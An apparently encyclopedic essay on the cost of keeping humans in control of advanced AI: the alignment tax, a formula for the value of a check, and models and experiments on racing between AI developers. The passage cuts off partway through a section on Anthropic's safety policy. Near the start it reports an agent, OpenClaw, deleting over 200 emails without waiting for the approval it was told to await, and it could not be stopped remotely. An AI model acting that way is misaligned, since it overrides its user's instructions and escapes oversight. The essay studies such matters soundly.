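# Competition and the cost of keeping humans in control of advanced AI

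## What human control costs, and how to measure it

Human control of an AI system is people's ability to see what the system is doing, to refuse or correct it, and to stop it. Control usually delays the system while it waits for an answer, takes up the working hours of the people who answer, and prevents some useful actions. A developer or an army that fears a rival therefore has a reason to cut back on control. How strong that reason is depends on how large these drawbacks are and whether technical research can reduce them.

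In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent (a system that can take actions, such as running commands, as well as answer questions). TechBriefly (2026) reported that Yue told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. Human control in this arrangement adds a little work and delay, because someone has to read and approve the suggestions before the agent acts. The agent worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when Yue connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for approval. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

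Yue wanted a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. But she had only put this requirement in the agent's instructions, which the agent could fail to follow. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Yue ended up in roughly that position by accident, but the only working off switch was out of her reach. Conservative design means building a system to do less, ask more or accept being stopped, even where acting freely might score higher. A simple example is an email agent that can archive messages but cannot delete them. Oversight is the broadest of these terms and covers any check on an AI system's actions or outputs, whether by a person or by a tool that people set up and can overrule.

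Having a person somewhere in the process adds cost but doesn't guarantee that they can prevent harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. The European Union's AI Act requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies this as the only place in the Act that demands a built-in ability to halt. It also cites a study of forty-one oversight policies, which concluded that the policies make algorithms look legitimate by relying on human checks that people cannot actually perform.

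*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve each action when AI agents carry out long sequences of them. It recommends approval at chosen points, combined with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

### The alignment tax

The extra cost of making an AI system safe or obedient is known as the alignment tax, or safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano thought that making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants might conflict with making it competent, and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the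 tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, but if aligning a system destroys all its performance, the only choices left are unaligned AI and no AI.

Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page explains that paying it can mean persuading individual companies or governments to accept it, or helping a group of them coordinate so that they all accept it. Reducing it means finding ways to align AI with a tax low enough that developers will use them willingly.

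Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two similar ways to increase safety. Developers can use better techniques, which provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or they can set a larger safety budget, which means giving up more usefulness. The model works well when developers choose the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost, but badly when the pressure comes from regulators, staff or a public with other beliefs about what is dangerous, because developers will then choose whatever satisfies them. An effective technique can then go unused even if it would sacrifice little usefulness.

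Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's safety team, split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, into one aligned well enough to release.

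(AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a parallel split into performance, cost and date.)

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax in computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more computation while answering to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. Counted the same way as the two-answer case, it should be 30%, since the model would have written one of the four answers anyway.

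The figures in Leike's essay are old and concern InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He roughly guessed that this training cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once OpenAI could reuse its tools and data. Leike did not expect the improvement to continue automatically, because at some point more capable models need new alignment techniques.

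The size of tax a developer can accept depends on whether the taxed system has to compete with an untaxed one. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He adds that this is only a correlation and that the products differed in other ways. AI systems that do alignment research face much less competitive pressure. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax on that work would raise its cost to 11% of the budget, which a developer might well accept.

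### Can the tax be zero, or negative?

Some alignment researchers think a tax of zero is unattainable, mainly because people are slow and expensive. A system that pauses while someone studies its plan will finish later than one that doesn't. If it may carry out only plans that people understand, it cannot use any others. Testing before release, beyond what a developer would do anyway, takes staff and computing power away from the next model. On this view, every serious safety proposal has a tax, and the useful question is how big it is.

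*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues instead that some techniques make a system both safer and more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. RLHF made models less toxic, and the leading labs all adopted it because it also made them much more useful. Leike's essay reports that in OpenAI's tests people preferred, on average, the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* also cites 2022 work by Anthropic in which alignment training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

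Readers of the essay raised good objections. One observed that people who rate a model's answers reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. If a developer told the raters to ignore harmlessness, the model would probably come out at least as capable, so the harmlessness part still carries a positive tax. Another reader pointed out that money spent on alignment is a tax whenever the lab could have bought the same capability for less. The essay's writers agreed that even if alignment research often makes AI more useful, it does not follow that safe transformative AI is easier to build than dangerous transformative AI.

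Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. Measured against a raw pretrained model, RLHF plainly has a negative tax. But hardly any customers want a raw pretrained model, so a rival selling one poses little threat. The greater threat is a rival that uses the same training but leaves out the refusals or the approval step. And the complaint that people are slow concerns what happens while the system is running, which RLHF does not change.

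### Compared with what?

The measured effect of a human check also depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical example, an insurance clerk working alone decides 80 out of 100 claims correctly, an AI system working alone decides 92, and the two together decide 88. Together they get eight more claims right than the clerk alone, but four fewer than the AI alone.

Both statements are true, but they matter for different decisions. An insurer deciding whether to buy the system should compare the clerk and the AI together with the clerk alone. An insurer that already has the system and is deciding whether to keep the clerk's sign-off should compare the pair with the AI alone. Competition can push a company from the first comparison to the second. As long as all its competitors rely on clerks alone, an insurer that uses the pair outperforms them. Once one insurer lets the system decide by itself,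 the others have to consider how much their clerks improve on the system's decisions.

The cost of oversight is what people lose in performance, money or time compared with running the same AI system unchecked, minus the losses that oversight prevents. The cost is negative when oversight prevents more losses than it causes.

### What one check is worth

For a single action, the net gain from checking is

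**p·c·L − (1−p)·f·V − r**

where

- p is the chance that the action is harmful,
- c is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the check stops,
- L is the loss from a harmful action,
- f is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the check wrongly stops,
- V is the value of a harmless action,
- r is the cost of the review, delay included.

p·c·L is the harm the check prevents on average, and (1−p)·f·V is the good work it blocks by mistake. The cost of oversight is the same expression with its sign reversed.

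Suppose a harmless action is worth 1 and a harmful one does 100 in damage. The check catches 80% of harmful actions (c = 0.8), wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones (f = 0.02) and uses up a tenth of a harmless action's value each time it runs (r = 0.1). If 1% of actions are harmful, the check prevents an average of 0.80 in damage per action, loses about 0.02 in blocked good work and uses up 0.10, for a net gain of about 0.68. If only 0.1% are harmful, it prevents 0.08 in damage but still loses about 0.12 in total, for a net loss of about 0.04. The check breaks even when the share of harmful actions (p) is about 0.15%, or one in about 670.

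The reviewer is equally good in both cases, so the check stopped being worthwhile because the agent got safer. The stakes matter just as much. With L at 10,000, the same check breaks even when about one action in 67,000 is harmful.

Checking only the riskiest actions can produce a net gain even when checking every action produces a net loss. Suppose that 0.1% of all actions are harmful, but that they all fall within a recognisable tenth of actions, where the rate is 1%. Checking everything loses 0.04 per action. Checking only the risky tenth gains 0.68 per action checked, or about 0.07 averaged over all actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers rules of thumb for identifying the risky actions. Deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always warrant approval, while reading files and searching the web generally do not. Actions that are new in the context, or that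 affect other people, deserve a closer look.

The formula simplifies in at least two ways that matter. It treats c as fixed, whereas review gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes. An unnecessary check can therefore lower the value of the necessary ones. (The 0.8 here is just an assumption; researchers have measured catch rates for coding agents.)

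It also treats each action separately, although one mistake can feed into the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a model that includes this. Write h for the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and a for the share of actions that nobody reviews. The model multiplies h by (1 + βa), where β stands for how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed is then

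**a\* = (r − h) / (2βh)**

whenever that number lies between 0 and 1. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the answer is all or nothing: review every action if h exceeds r, and otherwise review none. If they do spread, a mixture can be best. In the worked example, harm per action is a third of the review cost and the best a\* is 0.78, so a person should review about a fifth of the actions. Without the spreading, the same agent would get no review at all.

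### When somebody else bears the loss

So far L has included everyone's losses, but a developer deciding whether to keep a check may count only its own. The losses it ignores because they fall on others are called an externality.

In the earlier case where 1% of actions are harmful, a developer that bears only a tenth of L avoids 0.08 of loss per action by running the check, which costs it about 0.12. Dropping the check therefore saves the developer 0.04 per action, but society loses 0.68. Bearing a tenth of the damage has the same effect on the developer's decision as making the agent ten times safer. The harm rate at which the check breaks even for the developer rises from 0.15% to about 1.5%, and between those rates the developer drops a check that society wants.

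There is no rival anywhere in this calculation. Models of racing between developers add one, and with it the fear of losing.

Either of Christiano's two responses would lead the developer to keep the check in this example. The law could make the developer bear a little over 15% of L, or, with no change in the law, research could bring the cost of review down from 0.10 to below 0.06. Cheaper review would not be enough for a developer that bears only 1% of L, however. It would reject even a free check, because the cost of false alarms alone (about 0.02) exceeds the 0.008 of its own losses that the check prevents.

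Developers can also disagree with everyone else about p. Redwood Research mentions different prior beliefs about the risk of misalignment, as well as commercial gains that outsiders do not share. Evidence might change a developer's mind about p. It helps much less when the problem is an externality, such as those commercial gains, because the developer may already agree about the danger.

### Reasons apart from performance

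If preventing losses were the only reason for human control, people should give it up wherever AI becomes reliable enough. In November 2026, several leaders of AI companies publicly debated roughly this point.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report of 25 November, Mills (2026) described a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They believed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to driverless cars, arguing that people ought to drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That same month he argued that democracies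 may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. He also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future".

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its story. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination", Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a central authority might decide faster but people would still be wrong to give up governing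 themselves. Amodei opposes AI that governs society, but thinks more autonomy is often desirable for AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

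The driverless-car argument fits the formula well, since a check has a negative net gain when the AI does better alone than with a person checking it. Legitimacy does not fit, because a check's catch rate has no bearing on who is entitled to decide. The hard cases are tasks that are also acts of government, such as distributing resources across an economy. Amodei's 2024 essay imagined, as one possibility, AI systems doing this according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

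Another reason for control is the chance to correct mistaken goals. The formula assumes that p is known. If a system has learned a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, its good record so far may be a poor guide to what it will do with more power or in new circumstances, and many of its actions could turn out harmful at the same time. The ability to stop and retrain it is then valuable even in years when nobody uses it, and a tally of single actions will miss that value. Amodei raised a version of this concern in his reply, writing that if AI builds successive generations of AI with too little supervision, their capabilities could advance faster than people can control or adapt to. Castro paired this with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People in that position might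 still be able to stop an AI system, but they would have trouble knowing when to do so.

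## Models and experiments on racing between developers

A safety check takes time and blocks some good work, and a developer with a rival may also lose its lead. Researchers have built several mathematical models of races between developers. In most of them, a developer can be safer only by being slower or less capable, which makes it less likely to win. Human control has the same effect when approvals, pauses or conservative design delay a system or its development.

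### Cutting corners to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for hostility. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

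The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

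**s = μ / (e·n)**

or at complete safety if μ is at least e·n. Doubling the number of teams therefore does as much damage as doubling the hostility between them. A large μ helps, because when teams differ a lot in skill, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up (again with a maximum of 1). At that level the runner-up no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake it. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

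| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row here, but it can lower the risk when μ is large and teams know only their own capability. In that case, the weak teams that cut corners on safety rarely win against a larger field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

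Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry into more firms is dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if someone reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual work. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to bind themselves and a cautious public competitor can each improve outcomes in some environments.

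Armstrong and colleagues' surprising finding that ignorance of capabilities is safest may not hold up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. The 2013 model also has teams choose their safety level only once, so no team can use what it learns about a rival to reward restraint or respond to recklessness.

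### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power (compute) between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. A lab's total compute doubles every six months, however it is divided. The speed of progress grows with the square root of research compute, so a lab needs four times as much to go twice as fast. A lab that slows down also has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. For both reasons, halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about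 22.

The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophic failure or loss of control occurs:

**hazard = (h + k·pace)·e^(−S)**

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability, k·pace is the danger of training ever stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

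"The value of a month" is the amount by which H falls when the labs take one month longer. Delay reduces danger by giving safety research more time, but it also adds a month of exposure to the dangerous models already in use. When all three labs race at full speed, one more month lowers H by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan gives the difference, the value of a month, as 8.3%.

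A single lab that slows down gets only part of this benefit. If it slows down by a month, its two rivals go on producing their share of the danger, so H falls by only a third of 8.3%, or about 2.75%. The lab also loses 0.25% because money later is worth less than money now, and 2.5% because its chance of winning the commercial prize for leadership falls. These losses equal the benefit, so the lab stays at full speed. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so H falls by the full 8.3%. Nobody's chance of the prize changes, so each lab loses only 0.25%. Slowing further is worthwhile until the benefit of another month's delay falls to 0.25%.

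For N labs, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

**N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π**

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of what the labs are competing for, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. In Gan's baseline a one-year lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to 55%.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
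|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, yet the common rule in the table maximises only the labs' own joint payoff. It gives no weight to consumers or to anyone else a catastrophe would harm. In this model, the labs race against their own interests and would welcome a rule that bound them all.

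If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Requiring more safety research reduces risk, but less than limiting speed does. If every lab must put 25% of its compute into safety, racing labs put the rest into capability research and the risk is 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%.

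Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Because the accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed, it does not slow the race in the model, and making it law would not change that. The audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort, up to roughly the limit suggested by the 25% case. Gan's model does not cover how well the audits would work.

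In the model, perfect open source would slow the labs as much as the common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### How far to trust these numbers

The 75%, the 18 months and the estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40% are all inputs. Gan takes the first two from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgments, and uses the third to set how much safety research achieves. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their compute to capability research, and sets κ to the value that makes them do so. The model therefore calculates how much labs must want to be first if they race this fast, but doesn't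 predict that they will.

The importance of the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger its own research adds, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

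The calibration fails if the assumed risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8%. Impatience and the danger that labs leave out of their calculations would then push them past the 50% research share even with no prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for this model should be higher. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. If safety research yielded no new knowledge over time, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down.

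The labs in the model are also simpler than real ones. Each picks one research share for the whole period and can't react to its rivals. The labs place no value on revenue from customers, so a lab that could choose its own safety share would take the compute for safety away from customers. The model is informative about how fast labs choose to go, but much less so about whether a company would cut a safety team or an approval step to save money.

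### People playing the race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money, with each person acting as a company competing against one other. They recruited 471 participants online and included 338 of them, in 172 pairs, in the main analysis.

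In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

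If the game lasts nine rounds, its expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Each player is tempted to be slightly less safe than the other. Against someone who always plays Safe, choosing Unsafe in a single round wins the race outright, and it raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99 even when the maximum risk is 90%.

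Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60% (Cohen's d = −0.03, practically no difference). Their taste for risk, as measured by a choice between gambles, also did not predict how they played. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, a small to moderate difference (d of about 0.3).

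The other findings come from exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the simplest regression that includes the rival's last move, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. In fuller regressions, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 1.9 for a player who had just played Safe and was at an average position in the race. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is smaller still and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

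The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one full regression (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The data therefore support the idea that players match a rival's behaviour more strongly than the idea that they generally fear falling behind.

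The experiment shows that many people keep taking risks in a race even when two reckless players can expect to lose almost everything. It cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because everyone in it had a rival. Companies may act differently because they have boards, regulators and reputations, and much more than £2 at stake. Their failures can also harm outsiders, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk.

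### Does cheaper safety make a race safer?

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which research that lets developers make AI safer with less loss of speed may not reduce the danger. Suppose a breakthrough lets every company align many AI systems with little loss of performance. A few years later, the systems in use could be just as dangerous as before, because the companies have used the breakthrough to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk. This is called risk compensation. Competition strengthens the effect, which may also occur with seatbelts and bicycle helmets but is usually too small there to cancel their benefit.

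A small invented example shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Two developers choose speeds v and w. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, so the first wins with probability v/(v + w). Every unit of the winner's speed adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. The prize is worth 1, and losing or disaster is worth 0. The first developer's expected payoff is then

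**(1 − 0.01·v) · v/(v + w)**

In equilibrium both choose a speed of about 33, and the chance of disaster is 33%.

If research then halves the danger, each unit of speed adds only half a percentage point of risk. If both developers stayed at 33, the risk would fall to 17% and each could expect a payoff of 0.42. But either could raise its payoff to 0.45 by speeding up to 55, and then the other would respond. They settle at about 67, which gives the public faster progress, but the risk is 33% again and each developer expects 0.33, the same as before the research.

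The result changes if there is a technical limit on how fast developers can go. With a limit of 50, they would speed up from 33 to 50 after the breakthrough, and the risk would fall to 25%. With a limit of 25, they would already have been at the limit before the breakthrough, and the risk would halve from 25% to 12.5%. Modeling Cooperation draws the counterintuitive conclusion that a safety improvement may do most good when companies care little about safety, since they will already be pushing performance to its limit. Where companies are holding back somewhat, small improvements may only encourage them to hold back less. In special cases the total risk can rise, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

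A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the opposite answer. If a team loses k·s of its score for safety level s (the original model has k = 1), the equilibrium safety level becomes μ/(e·n·k). The speed that a team sacrifices, k·s, stays at μ/(e·n) whatever k is, so a lower k gives more safety for the same sacrifice. For two fully hostile teams with μ = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. Redwood Research expects better techniques to help in the same way when developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness.

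The two results differ because safety improves in a different way in each. In the modified Armstrong model, a precaution slows a team down less, but the team gains no more than before from each unit of speed. In the invented example, speed itself becomes less dangerous, which makes it more attractive. An approval system that interrupts engineers less often is like the first case. A training method that makes powerful AI models better behaved is closer to the second, and is more likely to lead developers to build and release more powerful models sooner.

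Gan's model falls between these extremes. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept the same research share, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, labs speed up instead, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the gain.

Jensen and colleagues ask a related question about the price of compute, which developers can use for either performance or safety. In their model performance p and safety s are

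**p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)**

where X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on each, and A and B are constants. The exponents β and α measure how well performance and safety respond to more compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. For identical competitors, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

Assume that α = β = 0.5, the odds against a disaster are 9 to 1, and cheap compute leads a lab to double its spending on both performance and safety. If θ = 2, the odds worsen to about 6.4 to 1, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. If θ = 0.5, they improve to about 10.7 to 1. Nobody has a good measurement of θ for frontier AI, so we cannot tell from the model whether cheaper chips would help or hurt.

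Subsidies also improve safety only under some conditions. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough discount on compute for one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer has room to be careful. A smaller subsidy may reduce safety. Even helping a somewhat more cautious developer can backfire by leading its rival to cut more corners. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

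### When competition favours restraint

The discussion so far has treated safety only as a burden in the race, but sometimes it helps sell the product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that market forces, liability law and regulation can all give companies reasons to develop AI responsibly. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but were unsafe. In their model, this corresponds to a low or even negative θ. However, customers must be able to recognise an unsafe product, and they have less reason to avoid one that mainly endangers other people.

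Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also thought companies would find it easier to cooperate on safety if they trusted one another and shared the losses when cooperation failed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how much cooperation shared losses alone could produce. In their model, two firms care only about profit, and each can see the other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within the level that current safety knowledge can make safe. Once either firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

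A firm's profit grows at rate α as it advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival does. Write λ for the danger of racing, averaged into a single constant rate. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

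To keep pace with safety, a firm must give up 1 − g of its top speed. If both firms do this, each loses α − β in profit growth per unit of speed given up, because its rival slows too. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the danger cutoffs are 0.5 for slowing together and 1 for slowing alone. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

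Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off showing restraint together, but neither can achieve this just by slowing down. In one example with λ = 0.9, a leader gets a payoff of 0.340 if it slows until its racing rival catches up, and 0.345 if it keeps racing. Here a credible promise to match a rival's restraint could change the outcome without changing the technology.

Faster safety research encourages restraint in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with safety research gives up only a tenth of its top speed. Trager and colleagues' developers respond to safety gains by taking more risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms give up less speed by staying safe. But better safety research may not end a race that has already started. When danger rises in proportion to how far the leader is ahead of safety research, racing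 can remain an equilibrium even as g approaches 1.

In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build a lead before its rival sees the model and reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the rival sees the model soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues instead advise keeping teams ignorant of one another's capabilities. The conclusions differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, which seems the more realistic assumption for companies that watch each other's releases closely.

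At high levels of risk, restraint is possible however long the delay. With a delay, though, joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every level of risk, so even great danger does not guarantee that the firms will slow down. Both firms in the model know how large the danger is, but a real company that believed λ was 0.4 when it was really 1.2 would think it was below both cutoffs and keep racing.

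## Company safety promises when rivals do not match them

The firms in these models choose their speed during the race, but several real developers have tried to commit themselves beforehand. Since September 2023, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have published frontier safety policies. These state how dangerous a model may become before the company has to add protections or stop.

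Most of the policies set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping an amateur to build a biological weapon. They specify the safeguards required for a model that reaches a threshold, and the company commits to holding back the model or halting its development if those safeguards are missing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, though these counts do not measure how strict the conditions are.

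A company's commitment to stop development is a form of human control over the whole programme, because it preserves people's ability to refuse the next model. How much the company gives up by stopping depends heavily on whether its rivals stop too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, made a fairly strict promise to protect models that reached certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at this threshold needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and prevent criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic expected the security work alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its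 employees. If tests could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

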